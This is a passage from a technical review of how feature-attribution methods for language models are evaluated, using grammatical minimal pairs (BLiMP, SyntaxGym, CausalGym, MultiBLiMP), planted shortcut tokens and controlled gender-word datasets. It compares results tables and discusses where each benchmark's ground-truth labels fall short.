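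These figures need to be compared with the random baseline, because a reciprocal rank of 0.35 is more than twice the chance level on BERT but about equal to it on GPT-2. A random guess is more likely to be right in a short text, and the median input was 28 tokens for BERT and 8 for GPT-2. Arras and colleagues attribute this difference in length to the tokenizers, but much of it must arise because BERT also sees the words after the verb.

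### Why per-token accuracy misleads

On Llama-3.2-1B, three of the metrics put AttnLRP clearly first, but per-token accuracy puts it below random scores.

| Method | Top-2 pointing | Relevance mass | Per-token accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALTI-Logit | 0.690 | 0.288 | 0.359 |
| LRP | 0.690 | 0.221 | 0.244 |
| AttnLRP | 0.884 | 0.387 | 0.382 |
| Gradient | 0.283 | 0.151 | 0.127 |
| Gradient times input | 0.365 | 0.183 | 0.512 |
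| Random scores | 0.241 | 0.127 | 0.501 |

Random scores have the right sign half the time, so they get about 0.5. A method that gave the subject 2.6 and every other word 0.01 would do much worse, because each 0.01 counts as a full mistake. The gradient's length is never negative, so it has the wrong sign on every token outside the subject, and its result of 0.127 is the subject's average share of the tokens.

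The metric assumes that no other word supports the correct verb, but English grammar does not require this. For example, the word "the" could add a little to the logit for "are" without determining it. Arras and colleagues reach the same conclusion about the assumption. However, they name the plain gradient as the best method on this metric, while in their results the best method was gradient times input.

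Relevance mass is less strict because it accounts for the size of the scores, but it still treats all positive scores outside the subject as errors. AttnLRP's 0.387 could mean that it spreads credit too widely or that Llama actually uses other words. Reciprocal rank requires only that the subject come first, which is easier to defend.

### An error in the labels

Ferrando and colleagues had run a similar test with GPT-2 small, in which ALTI-Logit's reciprocal rank was about 0.60. Arras and colleagues got 0.81 for the same method and found that the earlier benchmark had marked the first subject in the sentence as the ground truth, even if it belonged to a different verb. In a sentence such as "When the rain stops, the keys to the cabinet are", the label would be "rain", and a method that correctly chose "keys" would score lower. Arras and colleagues attribute the gap to the labels, though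 some of it may also come from differences in which sentences each group kept.

Labelling mistakes like this lower the scores of good methods more than those of bad ones. Random scores do equally well whichever noun is labelled, but a method that always finds the right noun is penalised for every wrong label. This narrows the gap between them, and a reader may conclude that no method works well. The corrected benchmark still relies on a parser that sometimes makes mistakes, so it would be worth checking a few hundred labels by hand.

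### Did the model use the subject?

The test assumes that when a model chooses the right verb, it does so because of the subject, but the choice could have another cause.

A model can choose the right verb form by luck, since there are only two options. GPT-2 small was right on 91.9 per cent of the sentences. If it guessed at random whenever it didn't use the subject, about 9 per cent of its correct answers would be lucky guesses. If it guessed "plural" instead, about 18 per cent would be, because two thirds of the sentences take a plural verb. On harder data, Ding and Koehn's transformer chose the right form in only 59 per cent of their constructed agreement sentences, so most of its correct answers could have been luck.

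The model could also get the number from a word other than the subject noun, such as "these" in "these keys" or "were" in "the keys that were in the cabinet". Ferrando and colleagues dropped two sets of sentences because many of the sentences began with phrases like "Many people", in which either word could determine the verb. Attractors make it hard to succeed by copying the nearest noun, but they don't stop the model from using words like "these".

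Several researchers have found signs that models use the subject. Hao's *Attribution Analysis of Grammatical Dependencies in LSTMs* (2020) found that LSTM language models were more accurate when LRP gave subjects higher scores than other words. In *diagNNose* (2020), a small model chose the wrong verb for "athletes", and the attributions showed that other words had outweighed the subject. *Attention vs non-attention for a Shapley-based explanation method* (2021) turns this idea into a test, in which the subject should get a higher score for the correct verb form than for the incorrect one. All of these findings depend on attribution methods to show what the model used, so using them to benchmark attribution methods would be circular.

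Better evidence comes from changing the sentence or the model and observing how the prediction changes. *How Distributed are Distributed Representations?* (Li, Wisniewski and Crabbe, 2022) reports a causal analysis of a related kind of agreement in French, where a past participle can agree with an object that comes before it. The model relied mainly on the object noun and the relative pronoun that refers to it. This supports the linguists' account but suggests that the ground truth should sometimes include two words.

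Linzen and colleagues ran a simpler check in 2016. They wrote 40 sentences such as "The toys of the boy", covering all four combinations of singular and plural nouns. Their network predicted the right number for all 40, so its prediction always matched the first noun, whatever the number of the second. They then replaced "of" with "that", as in "The toys that the boy", which makes the second noun the subject of the next verb. The network made only three mistakes in 40.

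A benchmark could apply the same check to natural sentences by changing the subject's number and keeping only the sentences in which the model's preferred verb changes too. This would remove many lucky guesses. It still wouldn't prove that the subject should get the highest score, because words like "of" and "that" also help determine which noun is the subject. Agreement gives a strong reason to rank "keys" above "cabinet", but a weaker one to rank it above "to".

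## Minimal-pair collections and the grammar they cover

A benchmark that tested only subject–verb agreement would favour attribution methods that happen to work well on nouns. The Benchmark of Linguistic Minimal Pairs, or *BLiMP* (Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues, 2019), is the obvious source of other rules. It divides 12 areas of English grammar, called phenomena, into 67 narrower patterns, called paradigms. Each paradigm has 1,000 generated pairs of sentences, one acceptable and one not, such as "Katherine can't help herself" and "Katherine can't help himself". A model passes if it gives the acceptable sentence the higher probability.

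Linguists wrote the templates, and a program filled them from a vocabulary of over 3,000 words. Twenty native speakers then judged five pairs from every paradigm. Their majority choice matched the intended one 96.4 per cent of the time, and two further paradigms failed this check. The best model of the time, GPT-2, chose correctly in 81.5 per cent of pairs, while individual people did so in 88.6 per cent.

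Warstadt and colleagues built BLiMP to test models, so it doesn't record which word makes a sentence acceptable. An attribution method should often identify a word other than the one that differs between the two sentences in a pair. For example, when a pair differs only in "herself" and "himself", those words are the outputs to explain, and the evidence for choosing between them is "Katherine", which appears in both sentences.

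### From pairs to prompts

To use a pair for attributions, a researcher has to turn it into a prompt and a next word. Warstadt and colleagues describe two ways to do this. In the one-prefix method, the sentences start the same but differ in a critical word, as in "The cat eats" and "The cat eat". In the two-prefix method, the beginnings differ and the critical word is the same, as in "The cat eats" and "The cats eats". The one-prefix method suits contrastive targets, while the two-prefix method is closer to a controlled perturbation because it changes the prompt.

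Both methods require the critical word to determine whether the sentence is acceptable, but in many BLiMP pairs it doesn't. For example, "Joel discovered what Patricia might take the vase" is unacceptable only because it ends at "vase". Adding "from" would make it acceptable, so "the vase" is not yet an error for a model that processes text from left to right.

In *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, Yin and Neubig (2022) used the one-prefix method to test whether contrastive targets give better explanations than a single logit. They chose five phenomena and wrote rules to mark the evidence word. For a reflexive pronoun, the rule marks the earlier words that refer to the same person. For a noun, it marks the determiner ("that" or "those"), and for a verb, it marks the subject. They mention 12 paradigms but give results for 11.

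Feng, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling and Manipulating Prompt Influence in Large Language Models*, reused the same 11 datasets because a language model can complete them as ordinary text. Each item has a prompt, a target word and an alternative. Other BLiMP paradigms would also fit. To test their methods, Feng and colleagues replaced tokens with spaces and measured the change in output, instead of scoring the methods against the evidence words. This brings back the problems of deletion tests.

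Minimal pairs show that a label marking the word that explains a model's preference is correct only for a particular pair of outputs. After "Amanda was respected by some", the word "respected" explains why the model prefers "waitresses" to "pictures", but "some" explains why it prefers "waitresses" to "waitress". The second contrast is weaker, since "some waitress" is also possible English.

### What the labelled pairs showed

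The table gives the mean reciprocal rank of the evidence word for five of Yin and Neubig's datasets, using the 1.5-billion-parameter version of GPT-2. Distance is the average number of tokens from the evidence word to the word being predicted.

| Dataset | Distance | Random scores | Gradient times input, single logit | Gradient times input, contrastive | Erasure, single logit | Erasure, contrastive |
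|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender of a reflexive pronoun | 2.94 | 0.718 | 0.468 | 0.791 | 0.764 | 0.964 |
| Determiner next to its noun | 1.00 | 0.449 | 0.983 | 0.603 | 0.604 | 0.363 |
| Determiner, adjective, noun | 2.05 | 0.406 | 0.354 | 0.482 | 0.583 | 0.680 |
| Subject and verb with an attractor | 3.94 | 0.494 | 0.369 | 0.631 | 0.434 | 0.502 |
| Subject and verb, regular plurals | 1.13 | 0.853 | 0.944 | 0.889 | 0.718 | 0.836 |

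Contrastive targets usually helped slightly. On average across the 11 datasets, they raised gradient times input from 0.60 to 0.66 and erasure from 0.60 to 0.65. Random scores averaged 0.57.

With a single logit, gradient times input gets a nearly perfect 0.983 when the determiner is right before the noun, but it does worse than random scores when an adjective comes between them. Yin and Neubig note that this method usually gives its highest score to the last token of the prompt, so the 0.983 probably reflects the determiner's position.

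Short prompts are another weakness. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022) reports that BLiMP sentences average fewer than 10 tokens, and the prompt is only part of the sentence. In "Jeffrey hasn't criticized Donald", the prompt is just "Jeffrey". Random scores therefore do well on the regular plurals, so the dataset can hardly separate good methods from bad ones.

### Which rules allow a word-level label

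The next table lists the 12 phenomena, each with a BLiMP example and a label for the evidence. The labels for agreement, reflexives, determiners and "respected" follow Yin and Neubig's rules. The other labels are proposals based on the same idea.

| Phenomenon | Paradigms | Acceptable / unacceptable | Proposed label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject–verb agreement | 6 | A sketch of lights doesn't / don't appear. | "sketch" (perhaps also "A") |
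| Reflexive pronouns | 2 | Katherine can't help herself / himself. | "Katherine" |
| Determiner–noun agreement | 8 | Craig explored that grocery store / stores. | "that" |
| Negative polarity items | 7 | Only / Even Bill would ever complain. | "Only", if its scope includes "ever" |
| Quantifiers | 4 | No boy knew fewer than / at most six guys. | "No", with its scope |
| Binding | 7 | Carlos said that Lori helped him / himself. | "Lori" and the start of a new clause |
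| Control and raising | 5 | There was bound / unable to be a fish escaping. | "There" |
| Argument structure | 9 | Amanda was respected by some waitresses / picture. | "respected" here; often no word |
| Filler–gap dependencies | 7 | Brett knew what / that many waiters find. | "what" and a missing object |
| Irregular forms | 2 | Aaron broke / broken the unicycle. | No word: "has" is missing |
| Islands | 8 | Which bikes is John fixing? / Which is John fixing bikes? | No word: the order differs |
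| Ellipsis | 2 | He cleans one important book and she cleans a few. / He cleans one book and she cleans a few important. (shortened) | No word: the order differs |

A single label is best justified for agreement, reflexives and determiners, because one word controls the form of another. Even here, other words can carry the same information. In "Many teenagers were helping themselves", "many" and "were" also show that the subject is plural. A name like "Katherine" is good evidence for the gender of a reflexive only if the model associates the name with women, and Warstadt and colleagues acknowledge that they relied on stereotyped pairings of names and genders.

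Negative polarity items are words such as "ever" and "any", which normally need a negative or similar word to license them. "Only" licenses "ever" in "Only Bill would ever complain", but "even" wouldn't. "Ever" must also be within the licensing word's scope, the part of the sentence that word affects. In BLiMP's acceptable sentence "Only those doctors who Karla respects ever conceal many snakes", "ever" is within the scope of "only". If "only" moves to just before "Karla", its scope shrinks to the clause about her, and it no longer licenses "ever". "Only" comes before "ever" in both versions, so a method that ranked "only" first in both would miss the difference. A better test would check that "only" adds more support for "ever" when "ever" is within its scope.

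Yin and Neubig's rule for polarity items is hard to defend. One of their prompts is "Even these trucks have", which can continue with "often" but not "ever". They mark "even" as the evidence and describe it as a polarity item. But "These trucks have ever slowed" is just as bad without "even", because "ever" needs a licensing word and the sentence has none. Contrastive gradient times input had a mean reciprocal rank of 0.759 on this dataset, but a high score for finding "even" is little evidence of the method's quality.

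Islands are parts of a sentence that a question word cannot be moved out of. "Who has Colleen aggravated before kissing Judy?" is acceptable, but "Who has Colleen aggravated Judy before kissing?" isn't. The two sentences differ only in word order, which a list of word scores cannot represent. Ellipsis pairs have the same problem. For argument structure, which concerns the subjects and objects a verb can take, only some pairs have a word to label. "Respected" is a reasonable label in the sentence about Amanda, but "A screen was cleaning" is bad because "cleaning" lacks an object, and a missing word can't receive a score. A benchmark could still use pairs without a word to label to compare explanations, but not to check whether a method finds the right word.

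### SyntaxGym and CausalGym

SyntaxGym, an online collection from 2020, varies both the prompt and the next word. One item pairs each of two prompts, "The author near the senators" and "The authors near the senator", with both "is" and "are". A model must give "is" the higher probability after the first prompt and "are" the higher probability after the second, so it can't pass by always favoring one verb. *Assessing the Syntactic Capabilities of Transformer-based Multilingual Language Models* (2021) lists 34 sets of these English tests and adds a Spanish version.

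These sets are small, with only about 20 to 40 examples per pattern, according to *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026). If a method found the right word half the time, 30 examples would give a standard error of about 9 percentage points, compared with 1.6 for 1,000 examples. The same paper argues that some of SyntaxGym's filler–gap tests don't suit models that read from left to right, for the same reason as with Joel's vase.

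Arora, Jurafsky and Potts (2024), in *CausalGym*, turned SyntaxGym's items into templates that can generate many more pairs. They kept only acceptable sentences, so "The author near the senators" leads to "is" and "The authors near the senators" leads to "are". Their benchmark has 29 tasks, one of them new. It tests methods that look inside a model for a direction, meaning a particular combination of the numbers in its internal vectors, that carries a feature such as grammatical number. The test works as follows:

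1. Run the model on both prompts and save the vector at the same position and layer in each.
2. In the "author" vector, replace the component along the chosen direction with the one from the "authors" vector.
3. Let the model finish its calculation and compare the probabilities of "is" and "are" with those before the change.

The score is a log odds-ratio. Suppose "is" was nine times as likely as "are" before the change, and "are" was four times as likely as "is" afterwards. The score is the natural logarithm of 9 × 4, or about 3.6. A score of 0 means the change had no effect.

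Arora and colleagues tested seven methods on Pythia models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains its direction to produce the swapped output, had by far the largest effect, with an average score of 9.95 on the largest model. A linear probe, which learns to classify the vectors without using the model's outputs, scored 3.42, and a random direction scored 0.01.

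They then replaced the correct next words with arbitrary ones, such as "dog" for one kind of prompt and "give" for the other. The model has no grammatical mechanism linking these words to the prompts, so a method that can still produce them is partly creating the effect it is meant to find. After they subtracted the effects on this control task, the probe led DAS by 3.79 to 2.48 on the largest model. Much of DAS's earlier advantage therefore came from its training on the outputs. A test of attributions should include a similar control for any method with trainable parameters.

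CausalGym has pairs that an attribution benchmark could use, although it doesn't score words itself. In one task, "No athlete that loved the ministers has landed" should be followed by "any", and the same prompt with "The" in place of "No" should be followed by "some". Arora and colleagues also found that in one Pythia model the information about negation moves from "no" to "that", then to "has", and finally to the main verb. An attribution method that scored the vectors in a middle layer might therefore highlight "has", which would be accurate about the model but wrong as an answer to a question about the input words.

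### Where the model's surprise falls

*Is my model perplexed for the right reason?* measures how improbable a token is by its perplexity, which is 1 divided by the probability the model gave it, so a token with a probability of 0.01 has a perplexity of 100. The researchers put both sentences of a minimal pair in a prompt that labelled one grammatical and the other ungrammatical, then swapped the sentences so that the labels were wrong. They measured what share of the total change in perplexity occurred at the words that differ, such as "herself" and "himself".

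The researchers tested four models with between 3 and 7 billion parameters. The differing words had more effect than other words, but the researchers conclude that the differing words never fully explain the shift and that models also rely on unexpected cues. On two BLiMP paradigms, one for reflexives and one for argument structure, the differing words explained at most about half of the shift. In the DUST dataset, which pairs ambiguous sentences with clear ones, the differing words sometimes explained all of it, so "never" is too strong for individual sentences.

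The figure of one half also needs caution, because the score behind it averages the shares of the differing words instead of adding them. If "herself" and "himself" each accounted for half of the change and no other word changed, the average would be 0.5, and it would stay there after the score subtracted the share of a typical token, which would be zero. About half is therefore close to the maximum for a pair with two differing words. The researchers' sanity check supports this reading, since the score peaked at only 0.5 to 0.6 on strings of nonsense words in which one real word should explain nearly everything. They also computed a simpler score that adds the shares and has no such ceiling, and it supports their general conclusion better.

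The study has a more basic limit as a guide to attributions, because it shows which words the model gave low probability but not why. A model might give low probability only to "himself", either because of "Katherine" or because "herself" is more probable after "help" whatever the name. Changing "Katherine" to "Patrick" and checking whether the more probable pronoun changes would distinguish these explanations.

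### Generated and natural sentences

*Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (2023) criticises BLiMP's templates for often producing sentences with similar structures and implausible meanings. Warstadt and colleagues acknowledge that BLiMP contains implausible sentences such as "Sam ran around some glaciers", but argue that both sentences in a pair are equally implausible, so any difference in probability comes from the grammar.

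This is a good defence of BLiMP as a test of models, but a weaker one for attributions, because templates tend to put the evidence in the same place each time. A method that always highlighted the first word would be right for "Katherine can't help" and every other prompt of that form. Researchers should therefore report the results of always choosing the first word and always choosing the last, as well as random scores.

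Natural sentences vary more but contain extra cues, and their labels depend on parsing software. Warstadt and colleagues doubted that editing natural text would work for much beyond agreement. *RuBLiMP* (2024), a Russian collection, takes sentences from open text corpora, alters them by rule and filters out test sentences that models may have seen in training. This filtering matters for explanations too, because a model that has memorised a sentence may not need the grammatical rule. BLiMP has been public since 2019, so recent models may well have seen it. The best compromise is to generate new sentences for most rules and include natural ones for agreement, where parsers can label the evidence.

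### Languages other than English

*MultiBLiMP 1.0* (Jumelet, Weissweiler and colleagues, 2025) is the widest collection, with more than 128,000 pairs in 101 languages, but it covers only agreement between a subject and its verb or participle, in number, person or gender. The sentences come from treebanks, collections of text with the grammatical relations marked. Software found each subject and verb, then changed one of them to a form that breaks the agreement. Because this process already finds the subject, it could also supply labels for attributions with little extra work.

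They first had to check that each language requires agreement, by counting how often subjects and verbs match. When a plural subject comes before its verb, the verb is plural 98.9 per cent of the time in Dutch but only 16.1 per cent in Turkish, where marking the plural on the verb is optional. A designer who translated English agreement tests into Turkish would mark correct sentences as errors, because the subject often doesn't determine whether a Turkish verb is plural.

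Other collections cover more grammar in fewer languages. *Large Language Models as Neurolinguistic Subjects* (2024) describes a Chinese set that covers nine phenomena in 16,000 pairs and a German set that covers eight in 82,711 examples. The Chinese set covers fewer phenomena than BLiMP because Mandarin has little inflection, though it has other rules that a single word controls, such as the choice of classifier, a counting word that depends on the noun.

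*Copy First, Translate Later* (2026) describes MultiBLiMP as fairly simple, since models with only 125 million parameters average 95.8 per cent on European languages. This makes it useful for testing explanations, which requires sentences that the model gets right. Polarity items look harder. *BLiMPPI* (October 2026), a multilingual set, compares six models on its own pairs and on MultiBLiMP's. In Slovak, the models averaged 80.7 per cent on polarity items and 90.3 per cent on agreement. In Icelandic, the averages were 66.7 and 86.4 per cent, though there were only 47 polarity pairs. One model scored 6.4 per cent on those pairs, far below the 50 per cent expected from guessing. This suggests that the model consistently prefers the wrong sentence or that the pairs are faulty, and anyone planning to test explanations with them should first find out which.

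### A minimum coverage

A benchmark that claims to test how attributions handle grammar should cover at least the following:

- **Agreement:** subject and verb with an attractor between them, and determiner and noun with an adjective between them. A method then can't succeed by choosing the nearest word.
- **Reflexive pronouns:** sentences with a second person of a different gender, such as "The king who met Katherine hurt himself", so that the method has to choose between two plausible words.
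- **Polarity items:** pairs that change the licensing word, and pairs that keep it but change its scope.
- **Languages:** English, a language with gender agreement such as French or Russian, and a language with little inflection such as Mandarin, tested on classifiers and polarity items.

Each rule needs several hundred items in each language and its own published result, because an average could hide a complete failure on one rule. A benchmark can leave out islands and ellipsis until someone proposes a defensible label for them. It could include argument structure for the pairs where a verb such as "respected" clearly rules out the alternative.

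## Training data with planted or controlled cue words

The designer of a grammar test knows which word should decide the output but has to assume that the model relies on it. Researchers can avoid much of this uncertainty by controlling what the model learns. If they plant an invented word in the training data and make it the only clue to the label, a model that predicts the label correctly must be using that word, so an attribution method should give the word a high score.

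This also matches one of the main practical uses of attributions, which is finding shortcuts. Classifiers trained on film reviews can learn to rely on ratings such as "3 out of 10" and largely ignore the rest of the review. A developer would want to know this, but attribution methods often disagree. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) applied four methods to a film-review sentence containing the name "eastwood". Gradient length ranked the name highest, LIME and gradient times input ranked it lowest, and integrated gradients ranked it in the middle. A developer who suspected that the classifier was responding to famous names would have learned little from these rankings.

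### The planted-token test

Bastings and colleagues used three sets of English texts, each with two labels. SST-2 has short film-review sentences of about 20 tokens, IMDB has film reviews about ten times as long, and the third set has Wikipedia comments, 9 per cent of them toxic. For film reviews, the simplest version of the test works as follows:

1. Invent two tokens that never occur in the data, "#0" for negative and "#1" for positive.
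2. Copy a random review, insert one of the tokens at a random position, and set the label to match the token, whatever the review says. Add enough of these copies to make the training set 20 per cent larger.
3. Make a synthetic test set in which every review contains a planted token that determines its label.
4. Train one model on the enlarged data and another of the same design on the original data.
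5. Run both models on the synthetic test set. The first should get nearly everything right, and the second should do no better than chance.
6. Apply each attribution method to the first model and check whether it ranks the planted token highest.

Step 5 provides evidence that other tests lack, because the first model's accuracy shows that it has learned the shortcut and the second model's failure shows that nothing else in the reviews predicts the labels. Every model trained on planted data scored at least 99.7 per cent on its synthetic test set, and every model trained without it scored 50 per cent. The models trained on planted data still did their original task almost as well, losing at most 0.6 percentage points on average. Bastings and colleagues got very similar results on a harder synthetic test set, in which the planted token always contradicted the original label.

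Keeping the ordinary reviews makes the model more like one a developer would use. Researchers can get a firmer guarantee by building a model by hand, but they may learn less about trained models from its behaviour.

### Shortcuts with two tokens

A rating such as "3 out of 10" is a shortcut made of several tokens, since "3" alone doesn't make a review negative. Bastings and colleagues therefore tested two more complicated shortcuts as well as the single token:

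- **Token in context:** "#0" or "#1" determines the label only if another invented token also appears in the text.
- **Ordered pair:** both "#0" and "#1" appear, and the one that comes first determines the label.

They also inserted only one of the special tokens into some of the original reviews without changing the label. This taught the model that the token doesn't affect the label unless the other token in its pair is also present.

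The accuracy check is weaker for these shortcuts. Every text in the synthetic test set contains the complete shortcut, so a model that used only "#0" or "#1" and ignored the context token would still get 100 per cent. A faithful method would then leave out the context token, and the test would count this as an error. The lone tokens in the training data make such a model less likely, because it would often misclassify the reviews that contain them. A builder could rule it out with an extra test set of reviews that contain only lone tokens. The model should do about as well on these as on ordinary reviews.

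### What the methods found

Bastings and colleagues scored the rankings in two ways. *Precision at k* is the share of the *k* highest-ranked tokens that are planted, where *k* is the number of tokens in the shortcut. *Mean rank* is how far down the ranking one has to go, on average, to find all the planted tokens. If a shortcut's two tokens rank 1st and 13th, precision is 0.5 and the rank is 13.

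The table gives precision on SST-2 for an LSTM and BERT. LIME used 3,000 altered copies of each text, with missing words replaced by an unknown-word token.

| Method | LSTM, single | LSTM, context | LSTM, ordered | BERT, single | BERT, context | BERT, ordered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient length (L2 norm) | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Gradient, average of components | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.42 |
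| Gradient times input | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 |
| Integrated gradients, unknown-word (LSTM) or mask (BERT) baseline | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| LIME | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.77 |
| Random scores | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.10 | – | – | – |

On BERT, the gradient-length method scored 0.99 or more in seven of the nine combinations of dataset and shortcut. The exceptions were the two-token shortcuts on IMDB, where it scored 0.87 and 0.96. On the LSTM, it scored only 0.50 to 0.56 on all six two-token tasks, so it typically found one token and missed the other.

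Gradient times input showed the opposite pattern, finding the single token in SST-2 every time on the LSTM but only 29 per cent of the time on BERT. Even on the LSTM, its precision fell to 0.35 for the token in context on IMDB, where the mean rank was 212. A method that passes the single-token test may therefore be little help in finding a shortcut like "3 out of 10".

Implementation details mattered as much as the choice of method. Averaging a gradient's hundreds of components cut BERT's single-token precision from 0.99 to 0.41, because positive and negative values cancel out. For integrated gradients, using 1,000 steps instead of 100 made little difference, but replacing the zero baseline with the mask token raised precision from 0.29 to 0.71. LIME usually did better on BERT when it replaced words with the unknown-word token instead of the mask token. Bastings and colleagues suggest that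 this is because the mask token doesn't appear when BERT is trained on the task, which fits Hase and colleagues' warning about text unlike the training data.

These results come from small, older models (BERT has about 109 million parameters and the LSTM about 5 million), and each is based on a single training run. Results from later tests of other kinds only partly match them. In Arras and colleagues' agreement test, the length of the gradient also did best on the smaller BERT but performed about as well as random scores on Llama, so its success here is a poor reason to choose it for a current chatbot.

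### Removing the other clues

Bastings and colleagues' models still learn to judge ordinary reviews. In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2022) use a method that can make the original text useless for predicting the label. They keep each label with probability *r* and otherwise switch it, then alter the text to match the resulting label. The expected accuracy of a model that ignores the alterations is at most *r* or 1 − *r*, whichever is larger. When *r* is 0.5, the resulting labels are random and only the alterations predict them.

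A model could exceed this limit by luck, but not by much on a large test set. With random labels and 1,000 test texts, a model that ignored the alterations would reach 55 per cent accuracy about once in 1,000 attempts. An accuracy of 97 per cent is therefore overwhelming evidence that the model uses the alterations.

If *r* is above 0.5, the original text is still informative and the correct division of credit is less obvious. Zhou and colleagues calculate it with Shapley values, as in SHAP. The two players are the original features and the alterations, and the payoff is the model's accuracy. For a nearly perfect model, the alterations should get at least 1.5 − *r* of the credit, which is 70 per cent when *r* is 0.8. They applied this bound to image classifiers, but the calculation doesn't depend on images.

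Zhou and colleagues set two requirements for a correct attribution. Features that the model must be using should receive nearly all of the attribution. They measure this share as the sum of the absolute scores on those features divided by the sum over all features. Features unrelated to the label should receive a share that falls towards zero as the model becomes more accurate. Some methods select words without scoring them and could meet the first requirement by selecting the whole text, so Zhou and colleagues judge these methods by precision and recall.

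A model can also use the absence of a cue. If only positive reviews contained a planted word, a model could classify a review as negative because the word was missing, and an attribution method would have no word to highlight. Zhou and colleagues therefore count every part of the input that an alteration for any label could have changed. In their text experiments, they avoid the problem by altering the same kind of word under both labels.

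### Articles in beer reviews

Zhou and colleagues took 12,000 beer reviews and gave them random labels. They changed every article in the reviews labelled positive to "the" and every article in those labelled negative to "a". An LSTM with an attention layer classified the reviews with over 97 per cent accuracy. Articles made up 7.9 per cent of the words and received 10.3 per cent of the attention on average over 11 training runs, barely more than an even spread would give them.

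In a harder version, only the articles in one half of each review matched the label, while those in the other half were all "a" or all "the", chosen at random. When the second half matched the label, its articles received 12.0 per cent of the attention, and the uninformative ones in the first half received 12.6 per cent. When the first half matched, the averages were 15.9 per cent for the informative articles and 5.9 per cent for the others, but the first figure had a standard deviation of 25.7 points. In one run, attention picked out exactly the right articles. From that run alone, Zhou and colleagues might have concluded that attention was reliable, so Bastings and colleagues' single runs need some caution too.

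The model may still have been using the right words despite these results. Its attention weights apply to vectors that already combine information from across the review, so an article can influence the output through the vector of a neighbouring word. The weights are therefore a poor guide to which words are important.

Rationale models, which select some words and then classify the text from those words alone, did much better. When all the articles matched the label, nearly every model selected them almost perfectly. In the harder version, the models still selected almost only articles, but some models, especially those trained with reinforcement learning, missed informative articles and included uninformative ones.

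Zhou and colleagues recommend testing an attribution method before using it to explain a real model. The developer would train a similar model that has to use a known feature, then check whether the method finds it. This advice is sensible because the best method varies so much between models, but few developers could afford to train a copy of a large language model for this test.

### Controlled gender words

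Invented tokens such as "#0" are unlike anything in normal writing, and an explanation method might find them more easily than ordinary words. *GECOBench* (Wilming, Dox and colleagues, 2026) uses real words instead. A classifier must label each sentence as the female, male or non-binary version of an original. For example, "She touches the heart of her Aunt" becomes "He touches the heart of his Uncle" and "They touch the heart of their Parent's Sibling". A word such as "heart" appears in all three versions, so it can't help predict the label.

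The sentences come from Wikipedia's plot summaries of 100 popular books. *GECOBench* (Wilming, Schulze and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the paper, describes the labelling. Software split the summaries into more than 19,500 sentences and kept those of up to 30 tokens with a singular subject. The researchers removed sentences whose subject wasn't a person. Four annotators marked the words to change and settled disagreements by discussion. The researchers tried to automate the labelling with GPT-4, but it was inconsistent, especially in identifying human subjects.

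This produced 1,610 originals and two datasets of 4,830 sentences each, split into 3,864 for training and 966 for testing. One dataset changes all the gendered words. The other changes only those that refer to the subject, so the male version of the example is "He touches the heart of his Aunt". This task is harder because the classifier has to ignore the aunt's gender.

The ground truth in the non-binary versions may be flawed. Changing "she" to "they" also changes "touches" to "touch", so the form of the verb helps to predict the label. The earlier paper's example of the data format, "Paul loves his dog", marks "Paul" and "his" as ground truth but not "loves". The verb is irrelevant there because the example has only male and female labels. If the three-way task also leaves verbs unmarked, it penalises methods for highlighting a useful word.

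### Which parts of BERT were retrained

Wilming and colleagues trained different parts of BERT to see how the choice affected the attributions. BERT's embeddings are the vectors that represent each token before the attention layers combine them. The table gives the percentage of test sentences that each model classified correctly, averaged over five training runs. All the models except the unchanged BERT also had a newly trained classification layer.

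| Model | Embeddings | Attention layers | All gendered words | Subject words only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged BERT | Fixed | Fixed | 65.2 | 56.6 |
| BERT, new classifier only | Fixed | Fixed | 98.7 | 90.2 |
| BERT, new embeddings | Trained from scratch | Fixed | 99.8 | 96.6 |
| BERT, adjusted embeddings | Fine-tuned | Fixed | 99.8 | 97.4 |
| BERT, fully adjusted | Fine-tuned | Fine-tuned | 99.7 | 98.8 |
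| Small one-layer model | Trained from scratch | Trained from scratch | 99.5 | 85.1 |

They tested eight attribution methods, including integrated gradients, LIME and two forms of SHAP. They scored each method by the share of its total attribution that falls on the changed words, much like relevance mass in the agreement benchmark. A method that gives 0.9 to one of two changed words and 0.1 to an unchanged word scores 0.9. It isn't penalized for ignoring the other changed word, because the model may have needed only one of them.

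Most methods scored below 0.25 when only the subject words changed. They often scored higher when all the gendered words changed, partly because there were more correct words to find. Integrated gradients did best on all versions of BERT, while gradient times input did best on the small one-layer model. Similarly, gradient times input succeeded on Bastings and colleagues' LSTM but failed on BERT.

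The two tests measure different things, which may explain why the strong result for integrated gradients on BERT seems to contradict Bastings and colleagues. The length of the gradient can rank the right word first even when most of the total falls on other words, which would give it high precision at *k* but a low share.

No method matched a simple baseline that ignores the model and scores each word by its covariance with the label. This is weaker evidence against the methods than it seems, because the baseline measures almost exactly what the benchmark defines as correct.

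When all the gendered words changed, the two models with new or adjusted embeddings and fixed attention layers had more accurate attributions than the model with only a new classifier. All three classified nearly every sentence correctly. Wilming and colleagues conclude that BERT's original embeddings contain gender bias, which causes words such as "kitchen" to receive attribution. This is plausible, but their results don't establish it. The fully adjusted model also had retrained embeddings, yet its attributions were less accurate than those of the two models with fixed attention layers. This is possibly because its learning rate was 2,000 times smaller than that of the model with adjusted embeddings, so its embeddings may have changed much less. Retraining the embeddings could also have helped by making the gendered words easier to detect, without removing any bias. To test for bias more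 directly, researchers could replace "kitchen" with "garage" and see whether the predicted gender changes.

### The dispute over suppressor variables

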